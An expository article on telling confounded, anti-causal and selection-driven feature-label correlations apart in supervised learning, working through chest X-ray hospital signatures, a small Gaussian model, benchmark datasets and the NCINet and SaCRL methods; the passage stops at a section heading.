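# Confounded and anti-causal correlations between learned features and labels: telling them apart, and what a trained model captures

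## How a feature can predict a label without causing it

Supervised machine learning fits a model to examples that each pair an input, such as a chest X-ray, with a label, the quantity the model has to predict, such as whether the patient has pneumonia. A feature is any property of the input that is relevant to the prediction. Some features are recorded directly in the data, such as a patient's temperature, but most of the features a neural network uses exist only in its latent representation, the internal variables it computes from pixels or words.

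A feature can predict a label because it causes the label, because the label causes it (an anti-causal dependence), or because a third variable, often unrecorded, causes both (a confounded dependence). This third variable is a confounder. The three cases can look the same within one dataset, but differences between them appear when the data come from a different source, such as another hospital or a later year. Researchers call each source, with its own distribution, an environment.

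### A symptom and a scanner mark

Pneumonia makes people cough, so a cough predicts pneumonia. Giving a patient a cough suppressant is an intervention, meaning that it sets one variable, the cough, to a chosen value and leaves the other mechanisms alone. X causes Y if setting X in this way changes Y. The suppressant stops the cough but doesn't affect the pneumonia, so the cough predicts pneumonia without causing it.

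In a second example, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) studied 158,323 chest X-rays from three hospital systems in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. At Mount Sinai Hospital, 34.2% of the images had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center. The images also contained traces of the hospital they came from, such as the metal token that technicians place in the corner. A network trained to identify the hospital was right for 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai images. Ranking patients for pneumonia by hospital alone scored 0.861 on the pooled data, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

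The token predicts pneumonia because the hospital influences both. Moving the token to another film would not change whether any patient has pneumonia, and giving a patient pneumonia would not change the token. The cough is different because pneumonia causes it.

The arrow from hospital to illness mostly represents which patients get sent to which hospital. In *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing*, Feder, Keith and colleagues (2021) describe the same structure for written medical records, where a site may see more of a disease because of its location or speciality and may also open every record with its own boilerplate text. In the X-ray data, the hospital also affected the label directly. Zech and colleagues point out that the software that turned radiologists' reports into labels marked Mount Sinai images as positive more liberally, so two similar lungs could get different labels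 at different sites.

The X-rays also contain anti-causal features. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, and the tube shows up on the film, so the diagnosis causes the feature. The marks of a portable scanner can be both anti-causal and confounded. Staff use portable scanners for patients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, so the marks are partly an effect of how ill the patient is, but they also depend on which ward the patient is on.

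The hospital signature persists in pathology foundation models, which are newer and much larger networks pretrained on huge collections of microscope images of tissue. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) reports that all ten models tested encode the medical centre so strongly that it is easier to predict from their representations than the type of cancer. In *Do Center Biases Propagate?* (2026), Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues built training sets of constant size in which the association between hospital and diagnosis ranged from none to total, then tested on slides where the two were unrelated. Across six models and four datasets, accuracy fell as the association rose, although two of the models lost little accuracy on one breast cancer dataset.

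### Reading independence off a graph

In a causal graph, each variable is a node and each direct causal influence is an arrow, and the arrows never form a loop. Such graphs are useful because you can work out from them which variables should be statistically independent of which, and under what conditions. These independences all follow from three small patterns in the graph.

- **Chain**, X → M → Z. Pneumonia inflames the airways and the inflammation causes the cough. The ends depend on each other. Once M is known, X has nothing further to tell about Z.
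- **Common cause**, X ← M → Z. The hospital determines the token and affects the share of ill patients. Again the ends depend on each other, and again the dependence disappears once M is known: within a single hospital the token predicts nothing.
- **Common effect**, X → M ← Z. Suppose a ward admits people who have pneumonia or a broken leg, and suppose the two conditions are unrelated in the town. On the ward they are related. A patient there without pneumonia must have the broken leg. The ends start out independent, and knowing M *creates* a dependence.

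The common effect M, or collider, confuses people because it behaves in the opposite way to the other two structures. Knowing M opens the path between its causes, and knowing an effect of M also opens it, though less completely.

The rule for larger graphs, d-separation, applies these patterns along every path between two variables, whichever way the arrows point. Conditioning on a variable means looking only at cases that share its value. A path is closed if you condition on the middle variable of a chain or on a common cause along the path. It is also closed if it contains a common effect and you condition on neither that effect nor anything downstream of it. If every path is closed, the two variables are independent given the variables you condition on. An open path implies dependence only if we also assume faithfulness, which means that influences along different paths don't cancel exactly.

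### Causal and anti-causal learning

The distinction between the two directions of prediction goes back to *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012). Its setting has a cause, an effect and no unobserved confounder. In causal learning, the input is the cause and the label is the effect, while in anti-causal learning these roles are reversed. Anti-causal learning is common. The paper's example is handwritten digit recognition, where the label is the digit a person intends to write, and that intention produces the hand movement that produces the image.

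The direction matters because of an assumption called independence of mechanism and input. The mechanism is the distribution of the effect given the cause. The assumption is that it contains no information about the distribution of the cause, so if one changes, there is no reason to expect the other to change. In causal learning, the relation the model has to learn, the label given the input, should therefore stay the same when the distribution of inputs changes.

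In anti-causal learning, the distribution of the input given the label is stable, but the model has to learn the probability of the label given the input, which also depends on how common each label is. Suppose that everywhere, 80% of people with pneumonia cough and 10% of people without it do. The probability that a patient with a cough has pneumonia is then 81% where 34.2% of patients have it, as in the Mount Sinai images, and 9% where 1.2% do.

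Schölkopf and colleagues used this to predict when semi-supervised learning, which adds unlabelled inputs to the training data, would help. Unlabelled inputs can only improve the estimate of how the inputs are distributed. In causal learning, that distribution carries no information about the relation to be learned, so the extra data should be useless. In anti-causal learning, they might help. The researchers checked this prediction against results already published by others. Across 26 classification datasets, one semi-supervised method brought no significant improvement on the three causal ones and helped on several of the rest. In regression, semi-supervised learning reduced the error on all seven datasets they had sorted as anti-causal (p = 0.0156, the lowest value their test can give with seven datasets) and made little difference on nine causal ones (p = 0.65).

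This evidence is suggestive rather than strong, because the groups are small and the researchers sorted the datasets by their own judgement. For classification, they also grouped anti-causal and confounded datasets together, because in both cases the label given the input can depend on how the inputs are distributed, so unlabelled data may help. The experiment therefore compares causal datasets with all the others and provides no evidence about how anti-causal and confounded datasets differ.

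### Two arrows, two questions

Schölkopf and colleagues treat the input as a single variable, but a real input usually mixes a core feature C with a side feature A. The relation between C and the label Y holds everywhere and is the one worth learning, while A predicts Y in training without causing it. We therefore need to ask whether C causes Y or Y causes C, and where the correlation between A and Y comes from.

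People often confuse two questions, whether the label causes the input and why a side feature correlates with the label, partly because "anti-causal" can be an answer to either. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) uses the term for the first. Its anti-causal example is predicting a film's star rating from the text of a review, where the reviewer's opinion causes the words. The side feature is the film's genre, which correlates with the rating for a different reason, perhaps simply that fans of romantic comedies give higher ratings than fans of horror.

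In the best-known toy example in the field, the arrows point the other way. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, coloured the handwritten digits of a standard dataset red or green. The digit's shape (the core feature) determines the label, with a quarter of the labels flipped at random, and the label determines the colour (the side feature), again with some flips. Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma (2022), in *Modeling the Data-Generating Process Is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, classify this arrangement as "causal" because the label causes the colour. When a dataset is described as causal or anti-causal, readers therefore have to check which arrow the term refers to.

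The direction of the arrow between C and Y can be hard to determine. *Invariant Risk Minimization* ends with a dialogue in which one student rejects the account of digits as anti-causal. He argues that people looked at the images and wrote down labels, so the image causes the label, and that most supervised learning is causal. The other student answers with the example of an X-ray whose label comes from a biopsy rather than from anyone looking at the X-ray. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, calls the distinction "somewhat vexed" for text as well, since one can think of the writer who had an opinion or of the annotator who had to read the text. Much of this disagreement is about what the label is. The input comes before Y if Y is what the annotator wrote down, but after Y if Y is what the writer intended.

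In some models, the data have the same distribution whether the label causes the features or the features cause the label. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) describes a model in which the label causes the core features, then notes that the direction can equally be reversed, because the same distribution also describes a label that depends on those features through a logistic regression.

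### A small model with numbers

The origin of the side feature is easier to see with numbers. Let C, e and n be independent, each normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the core feature cause the label:

Y = C + e

Here e is everything that moves the label apart from C. The side feature comes in two versions.

- **Anti-causal:** A = Y + n. The label causes the side feature, as a diagnosis leads to a chest tube.
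- **Confounded:** A = e + n. The label has no influence on A. Instead e feeds into both, and so plays the part of the confounder. Think of C as what is visible in the lungs, Y as the recorded label, e as a hospital's habit of labelling liberally, and A as that hospital's mark on the film.

The anti-causal version is the opening example of Arjovsky and colleagues with one of their variances set to 1. A predicts Y in both the anti-causal version (correlation 0.82) and the confounded version (0.50), but setting A by hand doesn't change Y in either. The two versions differ when you intervene on the label, because raising Y by one unit raises the anti-causal A by one unit but doesn't change the confounded A.

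Few people who train models can intervene on the label, but the two versions also differ in how A relates to C, which can be checked without intervening. Without conditioning on anything, the covariance of A and C is 1 in the anti-causal version, where A = C + e + n includes C, and 0 in the confounded version, where A = e + n has nothing in common with C.

Now condition on Y. For normally distributed variables the covariance that remains is

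Cov(C, A | Y) = Cov(C, A) − Cov(C, Y) · Cov(A, Y) / Var(Y)

Y has variance 2 and covariance 1 with C. In the anti-causal version, A and Y have covariance 2, so the partial covariance of A and C given Y is 1 − (1 · 2)/2 = 0. In the confounded version, A and Y have covariance 1, so the partial covariance is 0 − (1 · 1)/2 = −1/2. A and C were correlated only in the anti-causal version before controlling for Y, and are correlated only in the confounded version afterward.

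| | Anti-causal, A = Y + n | Confounded, A = e + n |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of A with Y | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| Covariance of C with A | 1 | 0 |
| Covariance of C with A, given Y | 0 | −1/2 |

The same results follow from the causal graphs. In the anti-causal version, the only path is C → Y → A, and conditioning on Y closes it. In the confounded version, the path is C → Y ← e → A. Y is a common effect of C and e, so the path is closed until we condition on Y. This also explains the minus sign. If Y is 2, then C and e must add up to 2, so a higher C means a lower e and therefore a lower A.

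The label may instead cause the core feature, as in C = Y + m, where m is another independent noise term of variance 1. If the label also causes A, then Y is a common cause of C and A, and conditioning on Y separates them. If A is instead confounded with Y, say Y = U + v and A = U + n with U, v and n independent of each other and of m, each with variance 1, the path is C ← Y ← U → A. Conditioning on Y blocks this path, so it separates C from A here too. The covariance of C and A is 1 before conditioning and 1 − (2 · 1)/2 = 0 after.

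Kaur and colleagues prove more generally that when the label Y causes the core feature C, conditioning on Y is right whatever the origin of the side feature A, because Y is never a common effect on the way from C to A. Veitch and colleagues had already reached the same conclusion for a single side feature. Whether a side feature is confounded or anti-causal therefore matters for this choice only when the core feature causes the label. In that case, the two origins imply different independences, and enforcing the wrong one imposes a condition that the data do not satisfy.

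### Selection, and a confounder that works through the core feature

A side feature can also predict the label purely because of selection, meaning how the dataset was put together, with no causal connection behind the correlation. Arjovsky and colleagues describe a collection of photographs in which most cows stand in green pastures and most camels in deserts. Veitch and colleagues imagine a dataset of films with at least 100 reviews. If only excellent horror films attract that many reviews while most romantic comedies do, genre will predict quality in the dataset even if it doesn't among films in general.

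In graph terms, inclusion in the dataset is a common effect of the label and the side feature. A dataset contains only included cases, so using it means conditioning on inclusion. Suppose again that Y = C + e, but A is now independent noise of variance 1. Suppose also that we keep only the cases in which A and Y roughly match, meaning that Y − A + k is close to zero, where k is another independent noise of variance 1. Among the remaining cases, A and Y have a covariance of 1/2, and C and A have a covariance of 1/4. Given Y, the covariance of C and A is zero, so selection calls for the same conditioning on Y as an anti-causal side feature does.

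Selection that depends on the label also changes the relation between the label and the core feature, as Kaur and colleagues note in a footnote. In the full population, Y rises by 1 for every unit of C, but in the selected sample it rises by only 2/3. The relation that was supposed to hold everywhere stays the same only if C determines Y completely or if the noise in Y is unrelated to selection.

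Neither of the usual independences holds when a common cause U acts on both C and A but reaches Y only through C. For example, a clinic with many elderly patients sees more damaged blood vessels in the retina (C) and also has its own camera (A). The diagnosis (Y) depends on the clinic only through the vessels. If C = U + m, A = U + n and Y = C + e, the covariance of C and A is 1, and conditioning on Y only reduces it to 1/3. However, A is independent of Y once C is known. The camera therefore adds nothing for anyone who could read the vessels perfectly, even though it predicts the diagnosis.

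Conditioning on U would make C and A independent, which is possible when U is the environment and is recorded in the data. Kaur and colleagues show that when the core feature varies with the environment, the only independences that still hold are those conditioned on the environment.

| Why A predicts Y | If C causes Y | If Y causes C |
|---|---|---|
| Y causes A | C and A independent given Y | C and A independent given Y |
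| A confounder causes A and Y directly | C and A independent *without* conditioning, dependent given Y | C and A independent given Y |
| Selection on A and Y | C and A independent given Y | C and A independent given Y |
| A common cause acts on A and C, and on Y only through C | C and A dependent either way; A and Y independent given C | Does not arise: A would not predict Y by itself |

Wang and Veitch (2022), in *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning*, arrive at a related classification by asking what stays the same across environments. They assume a hidden factor that affects the input but not the label, and a hidden common cause that makes this factor correlate with the label more strongly in some environments than in others. Only three families of graphs fit these assumptions. If the label causes the core feature, the distribution of the core feature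 given the label stays fixed. If the common cause affects the label other than through the core feature, the distribution of the core feature stays fixed. In the third family, which includes the clinic with the elderly patients, the distribution of the label given the core feature stays fixed.

All these statements are about C, which is usually unmeasured. Only the input and a representation computed from it are available. Working out which row of the table a dataset belongs to is a separate problem, and it generally can't be solved from the data alone.

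### What counts as "spurious"

Most of the literature calls side features spurious, whether they are confounded or anti-causal. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) sets out the statistical sense of the word, in which a correlation is spurious if it comes from chance or a third variable rather than from causation. For example, high tides coincide with bright nights because of the moon, and changing the tide would not make the night brighter. By this definition, the confounded A is spurious, but the anti-causal A is not, because the label causes it.

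Arjovsky and colleagues use "spurious" differently, for a correlation that we don't expect to hold in the future as it held in the past. In their opening example, the label causes the side feature, but they still call the correlation spurious because its strength varies between environments. Rosenfeld and colleagues object to this usage and drop the term. They write in a footnote that it has come to cover any feature that correlates with the label without causing it, although the correlation "is *not* spurious" when the label causes the feature.

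I think the footnote is right on the logic, but I can see why the looser usage caught on. Someone deploying a model cares about whether the correlation will last, and only indirectly about why it exists. The two senses also overlap. Eisenstein points to a common argument that changes between environments tend to affect only a few parts of a causal system, and that correlations without a direct causal link are more likely to break. But that is only a tendency, and an anti-causal feature can be durable, as coughing is for predicting pneumonia, because pneumonia will keep causing coughs.

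Matt Gardner and colleagues proposed in 2021 that in language tasks every correlation between a single word and the label is spurious, which would let one identify spurious correlations without a causal account. Eisenstein responds with a toy grammar for restaurant reviews. Each sentence names a food, then has a plain or negated verb ("was" or "wasn't"), then an adjective. The label is whether the review is positive.

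If reviewers mostly praise pizza and mostly complain about sushi, the word "pizza" predicts a positive label, even though swapping it for "sushi" leaves a sentence's sentiment unchanged. The label is correlated with the word but not causally sensitive to it, as with the confounded A. Suppose instead that half of the positive reviews say "was delicious" and half say "wasn't disappointing", while the negative ones split evenly between "was disappointing" and "wasn't delicious". "Delicious" and "wasn't" each appear equally often in positive and negative reviews, so neither predicts the label on its own, but changing either one flips the sentiment.

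So a list of the words that correlate with the label would include "pizza", which doesn't affect it, and omit "delicious" and "wasn't", which do. The omission requires an exact balance that real text will almost never have. Nearly every word therefore correlates with the label to some degree, and Eisenstein concludes that telling the harmful correlations from the harmless ones requires knowledge of the subject that the correlations don't provide.

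## Finding out which structure a dataset has

The best evidence about where a side feature comes from is usually an account of how the dataset was built. Statistical tests come second because they need either a measured core feature or assumptions that the data can't confirm.

Finding the structure starts with the history of the data. If the label caused the feature, the correlation is anti-causal. If something earlier, such as the choice of hospital, set both, it is confounded. If a case needed a particular combination of feature and label to get into the dataset at all, the correlation comes from selection. More than one of these can be true, as with the marks of a portable scanner. The answers also depend on whether "the label" means what an annotator wrote down or the condition the annotator was trying to record, so it helps to settle that first.

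### Five datasets and their histories

Kaur and colleagues reason in this way about five public benchmarks. The table gives their verdicts, with their "causal" translated as "anti-causal".

| Dataset | Label | Side feature | Origin, according to Kaur and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Water bird or land bird | Background of the photo | Anti-causal |
| MultiNLI | Whether one sentence contradicts another | Negation words | Anti-causal |
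| CivilComments | Whether an online comment is toxic | Demographic group | Confounded |
| FMoW | Land use in a satellite image | Region | Confounded |
| FMoW | Land use in a satellite image | Year | Unrelated to the label |
| Camelyon17 | Tumour in a patch of tissue | Hospital | Unrelated to the label |

The verdict on Waterbirds is the most certain of these. Its images are birds from one collection of photographs pasted onto backgrounds from another. The background was chosen according to the label, so that 95% of water birds appear on water and 95% of land birds on land. The causal direction between bird and label is still debatable, since a person may have looked at the bird to name it, but the background is an anti-causal side feature either way.

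In MultiNLI, a writer receives a sentence and a target relation, then writes a second sentence to fit. Adding "not" is an easy way to write a contradiction, so the label produces the negation. Deleting "not" from a sentence often changes whether it contradicts the other one, so by the intervention test negation is at least partly a core feature, not just a side feature. Only the shortcut of counting negation words without reading the rest is spurious.

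CivilComments has the weakest case. Kaur and colleagues expect the demographic feature to be confounded because "there could be biases" in the data, which is compatible with several histories:

- Heated threads attract both abuse and mentions of particular groups. This is confounding.
- A commenter who sets out to abuse a group has to name it. If the label means the commenter's hostility, this is anti-causal.
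- An annotator reads the name of the group and rates the comment more harshly. Now the mention causes the recorded label, and it no longer fits the definition of a side feature.

One could check the last of these fairly easily by giving raters the same comment naming a different group. For a confounded side feature, whether to condition on the label also depends on the direction of the arrow between the core feature and the label. The dispute about annotators therefore matters for CivilComments but not for Waterbirds.

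For FMoW, Kaur and colleagues argue that some regions are over-represented under some labels because data were easier to collect there. They rule out other origins because nobody chose the regions by looking at the labels. But ease of collection affects which images enter the dataset. If airports were easy to find in one region and schools in another, inclusion depended on both region and label, which is selection. Region also influences what people build, and so affects the label through the core feature, as age does in the clinic whose elderly patients have damaged blood vessels. And since a person can recognise a region from its vegetation, the region may influence an annotator who judges land use from the image.

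The two "unrelated" verdicts are easier to check, because anyone with the data can count labels by year or by hospital. The reason given for Camelyon17 is that hospitals stain and photograph their slides differently. That explains why a slide shows which hospital it came from, but not why the hospital should be unrelated to the diagnosis. In the chest X-rays that Zech and colleagues studied, the hospitals differed both in how their images looked and in how common the diagnosis was. The verdict also applies only to a particular version of a dataset, because choosing different slides can change the association between hospital and diagnosis, as it did in Carretero and colleagues' experiment.

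Whether a feature is confounded or anti-causal can depend on what the label records. Kaur and colleagues take an example from *MIT Technology Review* in which patients who were lying down in some medical scans were more likely to be ill. They classify posture as confounded, but illness also makes people lie down. Posture is anti-causal if the label covers how ill the patient is. It is confounded if the label records only the presence of a disease, and general frailty makes patients more likely both to have the disease and to lie down.

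### Two correlations, if someone has measured the core feature

Suppose C and A are both available as numbers. In the small model with Y = C + e, the anti-causal side feature is A = Y + n and the confounded one is A = e + n. Dividing the covariances by the standard deviations gives two correlations.

| | Anti-causal | Confounded |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of C and A | 0.58 | 0 |
| Correlation of C and A, given Y | 0 | −0.58 |

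When the true correlation is zero, an estimate from 50 cases has a standard error of about 0.14, so 0.58 would stand out clearly. If the data are not normally distributed, zero correlation no longer implies independence, so the same comparison needs a test that detects any kind of dependence.

The comparison has limits that more data won't remove. Selection also produces the anti-causal pattern, and so does confounding if the label causes the core feature. The comparison therefore distinguishes confounding from anti-causal structure and selection only when the core feature causes the label.

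It also relies on faithfulness, so an exact cancellation can make it give the wrong answer. For example, if A = Y − C + n, the label causes the side feature, but Y − C equals e, so A takes exactly the same values as in the confounded version. Most researchers accept the assumption because such an exact cancellation would be an odd coincidence in nature.

The more practical danger is that the measurement of C contains a little of A. A neural network's "lung" feature may respond slightly to the metal token. In the confounded version, suppose that the available feature is C + A/3 instead of C. Given Y, the covariance of C and A is −1/2 and the variance of A is 3/2, so

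Cov(C + A/3, A | Y) = −1/2 + (1/3) · (3/2) = 0

Without conditioning, the covariance is 2/3, so a contamination of one third has turned the confounded pattern into the anti-causal one. The opposite error is also possible. In the anti-causal version, C − A/3 has covariance 0 with A, and −1/3 given Y, so the side feature looks confounded. Measurement noise that is independent of everything else weakens the correlations but leaves zero covariances at zero, so it causes neither error.

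### A decision rule that uses environments

Kaur and colleagues give a rule that needs no measurement of C. It uses the raw input X, the recorded side feature A, the label Y and the environment E:

1. If A and Y are independent, the side feature is unrelated to the label.
2. If they are dependent, check whether Y is independent of E given A. If so, the origin is selection.
3. If not, check whether X is independent of E given both A and Y. If so, the side feature is anti-causal. Otherwise it is confounded.

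The small model shows why this can work. Suppose a second environment adds 1 to every value of A, as a scanner with a different calibration might, and changes nothing else. For selection, assume the shift happens before cases enter the dataset. C is the only other input, so step 3 amounts to checking whether C has the same distribution in both environments given A and Y.

| | Expected Y given A, first → second environment | Expected C given A and Y, first → second environment |
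|---|---|---|
| Selection | 2A/3 → 2A/3 | Y/2 → Y/2 |
| Anti-causal | 2A/3 → 2(A − 1)/3 | Y/2 → Y/2 |
| Confounded | A/2 → (A − 1)/2 | (2Y − A)/3 → (2Y − A + 1)/3 |

The relation between A and Y persists after the shift only if it comes from selection, because the entry rule fixes which Y can occur with a given A. In the anti-causal version, C depends only on Y, so the scanner's calibration can't affect it. In the confounded version, A carries information about e, which becomes information about C once Y is known. Reading A correctly then requires knowing which scanner produced it.

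The rule holds if the core feature has the same distribution in every environment, the dataset includes all the side features, and all the side features that correlate with the label have the same origin. The first condition is the hardest to meet. Suppose the second hospital has sicker patients, so that C has mean 1 there instead of 0. The expected value of C given Y is then Y/2 in the first hospital and (Y + 1)/2 in the second, so step 3 returns "confounded" even if the side feature is anti-causal. Selection fails step 2 for the same reason, so the rule labels it "confounded" too. A result of "confounded" may therefore mean only that the hospitals treat different patients.

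The rule's logic creates two further problems. First, if the side feature A is the environment E, as with the hospital in Camelyon17, then Y is trivially independent of E given A, so the rule reports selection whenever A is correlated with Y. Second, the entry rule may vary between environments, as it does in Kaur and colleagues' own artificial selection data, where nearly all training cases satisfy A + Y = 4 and all test cases satisfy A − Y = 1. Step 2 then misses the selection and step 3 returns "anti-causal". This second mistake does little harm, since selection and anti-causal structure both call for conditioning on the label.

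Kaur and colleagues acknowledge that the rule has a limit. Once the core feature varies with the environment, observed data can't distinguish between anti-causal, confounded and selected side features, and the choice "needs manual input". Their method therefore requires the user to state the origin of each side feature. They consider this reasonable because knowing one relation is much easier than knowing the whole causal graph. It is reasonable for Waterbirds, but CivilComments suggests that it sometimes isn't.

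### NCINet: learning to recognise causal direction

Other researchers have tried to infer the structure from a trained network's representations. Wang and Boddeti's *Do learned representations respect causal relationships?* (2022) introduced NCINet, a network that takes 100 pairs of feature vectors and sorts them into three classes: the first variable causes the second, the second causes the first, or neither causes the other.

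Nobody has a large collection of real feature vectors with known causes, so Wang and Boddeti trained NCINet on artificial ones. They generated each effect as a function of its cause plus independent noise, with and without a hidden common cause, using five families of functions. One part of the network is trained on the known causal relations. Another predicts each variable from the other and compares the errors, since under suitable assumptions predicting the effect from the cause leaves the smaller error. A third removes information about which family of functions produced the data, so that the network doesn't learn patterns specific to how the data was generated.

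To test whether this carries over, they left one family of functions out of training at a time and tested on it. NCINet's average accuracy was 75.2%, compared with 71.4% for the best earlier method and 33% for guessing. NCINet was best on linear functions (64.2%) and on functions made by random neural networks (69.5%), but an earlier method beat it on each of the other three families. The component that removes information about the function family raised the average only from 74.8% to 75.3%, in a single run.

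They then resampled two image datasets, one of rendered shapes and one of face photographs, to impose a known relation on two labels, such as whether the mouth is open and whether the forehead is visible. They took feature vectors from networks trained to predict each label. In most cases, NCINet found the same relation between the vectors as between the labels. On the face photographs without resampling, a separate method suggested that smiling weakly affects how visible the eyes are. About 20% of the batches of feature vectors showed the same effect, and the other 80% showed no causal relation.

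NCINet is seriously limited for telling anti-causal from confounded side features because it has no class for confounding. A pair linked only by a hidden common cause shares the class "no causal relation" with a pair that has no link at all. Treating correlated pairs in that class as confounded would be unreliable, because Wang and Boddeti report that weak causal relations often land there too, so a weak anti-causal side feature would look confounded.

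They also concede that a direct causal relation is indistinguishable from hidden confounding "in the absence of strong assumptions". In the small model with normal noise, for example, A and Y predict each other with exactly the same error once both are rescaled to variance 1, so comparing errors gives a tie.

### SaCRL: weighing three constraints

Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, try to find the structure and train the model at the same time. Their method, SaCRL, considers three constraints that a representation might satisfy across environments, each matching one of the families of graphs that Wang and Veitch described:

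- **Conditional constraint:** the representation is independent of the environment given the label. This suits data in which the label causes the core feature.
- **Sufficiency constraint:** the label is independent of the environment given the representation. This suits a common cause that reaches the label only through the core feature, which Behnam and Wang call "confounded-descendant".
- **Marginal constraint:** the representation is independent of the environment. This suits a common cause that affects the label by another route, or "confounded-outcome".

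SaCRL measures how badly the current representation violates each constraint with the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). HSIC measures whether cases that are similar in one variable also tend to be similar in another. With a suitable measure of similarity, it is zero only if the variables are independent. For the two constraints that hold a third variable fixed, SaCRL first predicts the other two variables from it and then computes HSIC on the residuals.

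If V₁, V₂ and V₃ are the three violations, constraint k gets the weight

αₖ = exp(−βVₖ) / [exp(−βV₁) + exp(−βV₂) + exp(−βV₃)]

The training loss is the prediction error in the worst half of the environments plus a penalty that mostly reflects the smallest violation. The parameter β starts low, so all three constraints have some influence, and rises during training until one dominates. The method selects the structure whose constraint has the smallest violation at the end.

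A representation that maps every input to the same value satisfies the marginal and conditional constraints. It satisfies the sufficiency constraint only if each label is equally common in every environment, although Behnam and Wang state that it satisfies all three. SaCRL avoids this solution by starting from a model that ordinary training has already made predictive and by keeping the prediction error in the loss, which rises if the model discards all information. Behnam and Wang's theorems consider only representations that predict nearly as well as possible. The algorithm does not enforce this restriction, and the weight of the penalty determines how it trades prediction error against the constraint.

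#### What "anti-causal" means here

In SaCRL, "anti-causal" refers to the arrow between the label and the core feature, not to the origin of the side feature. All three constraints involve only the representation, the label and the environment, and in the small model C and Y are the same variables in both versions. A representation equal to C therefore gets the same three scores whether A is anti-causal or confounded. In Behnam and Wang's confounded-outcome graph, some features have both origins, since they are effects of the label and also share a hidden cause with it.

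Behnam and Wang's definitions also differ from Wang and Veitch's, where all three families contain a hidden common cause. Behnam and Wang define their anti-causal graph without one, as Y → X ← E, with the environment acting directly on the features. The features as a whole then vary with the environment even when the label is known, which violates the conditional constraint. The proof in their appendix uses different graphs, where the environment acts only through a hidden common cause, so the guarantee does not cover the anti-causal graph they define.

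Under that guarantee, SaCRL picks the right structure with probability at least 1 − 6·exp(−nη²/2048κ⁴), where n is the number of cases per environment, κ is 1 for the usual similarity measure, and η is the minimum violation of a wrong constraint. If η were 0.1, the bound would reach 95% at about 980,000 cases per environment. The artificial datasets had at most 5,000 cases in total, so the bound is of little use for them.

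#### How often it found the right structure

On artificial data with three environments and ten features, SaCRL identified the hardest structure in 68% of runs with 500 cases and in 95% with 5,000. With 2,000 cases, the success rate on confounded-descendant data was 71.5% for two environments, 89% for three and 97% for five. The rate for three environments fell from 89% to 79.5% when SaCRL committed to one constraint from the start instead of weighting all three.

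The equations that generated the data don't match the structures they are supposed to represent, despite the good figures. In the data for the confounded-outcome structure, the variance of the core features changes between environments, which violates the marginal constraint. These features satisfy the *sufficiency* constraint instead, because the label depends only on them, so "confounded-descendant" would be a defensible answer. In the anti-causal data, each label has probability one half in every environment. Any representation that meets the conditional constraint therefore meets the other two as well, so the constraints alone can't single out the anti-causal structure.

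A better test uses published causal networks, whose arrows other researchers had drawn. Behnam and Wang built five benchmarks from three such networks, and SaCRL chose correctly in 75% to 95% of 20 runs on each. Always giving the same answer would have been right on at most three of the five. None of the five has an anti-causal structure, because their method of building benchmarks can't produce one from these networks. The results also cover only cases chosen for being distinguishable. Behnam and Wang say they kept only benchmarks where the wrong constraint was violated by more than 5 standard deviations of chance variation, although they list the weakest at 4.2.

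SaCRL also reports the gap between its two largest weights as a measure of confidence. On artificial data, its answer was right in 42% of runs when the gap was below 0.1 and in 95% when the gap was above 0.5.

PACS, a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object, has no known causal graph. Behnam and Wang trained on three of the four styles at a time. SaCRL selected the confounded-descendant structure when photographs or cartoons were left out, and the anti-causal one when paintings or sketches were. Behnam and Wang take this as a sign that the method responds to the data, but it is also a reason for doubt, because leaving out the sketches shouldn't change whether a label causes an image. They also found that none of the three constraints held exactly on any split, so they describe the selected structure as the closest candidate rather than an identified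 one.

The check isn't fully reliable either. In another experiment, features and label influenced each other in adjustable proportions, so none of the three structures was correct. The check detected this at four of the five mixtures tested (average p between 0.01 and 0.03), but not when the two directions were equally strong (p = 0.18).

#### Accuracy on new environments

Behnam and Wang compared SaCRL with ordinary training and with three methods that always enforce the same kind of constraint. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) seeks a representation on which one predictor is optimal in every environment, VREx penalises differences in error between environments, and CIRCE enforces the conditional constraint. The table gives percentage accuracy on environments not used in training.

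| Method | Coloured digits | PACS | VLCS | OfficeHome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 27.2 | 62.2 | 74.3 | 56.5 |
| IRM | 21.3 | 62.2 | 74.5 | 56.1 |
| VREx | 24.3 | 62.0 | 73.6 | 55.9 |
| CIRCE | 10.3 | 61.4 | 72.8 | 56.1 |
| SaCRL | 45.2 | 64.3 | 78.7 | 59.6 |

SaCRL has the best result in every column, but its 45.2% on the coloured digits is below the 50% expected from guessing between two classes. Colour agreed with the label in 80% to 90% of the training images and in 10% of the test images, so a score below 50% suggests that the model still relied on colour. CIRCE's 10.3% is about what a model that used only colour would get.

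Behnam and Wang count the coloured digits as anti-causal because the label determines the colour, and report that SaCRL identified this structure in 92% of runs. But this describes only colour, the side feature. The relation between the digit's shape and the label is the same in both training environments, so a representation of shape alone satisfies all three constraints, and the data can't single out one of them as correct. CIRCE, which enforces the constraint Behnam and Wang regard as correct, did worst of all. They attribute this to its fixed penalty, which didn't overcome the model's reliance on colour in the training time allowed. If they are right, choosing the correct constraint can't by itself explain SaCRL's lead.

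The experiments on the three photographic benchmarks used a frozen image network with a small trainable part on top. When Behnam and Wang trained the whole network, on PACS with photographs left out, SaCRL scored 95.0%, ordinary training 95.1% and IRM 95.2%. They had also chosen the strength of SaCRL's penalty by its accuracy on data from the test environment, which nobody has before deployment. SaCRL may well be useful for training a model when the right constraint is unknown, but it doesn't test where a side feature comes from.

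### Why the two structures can produce identical data

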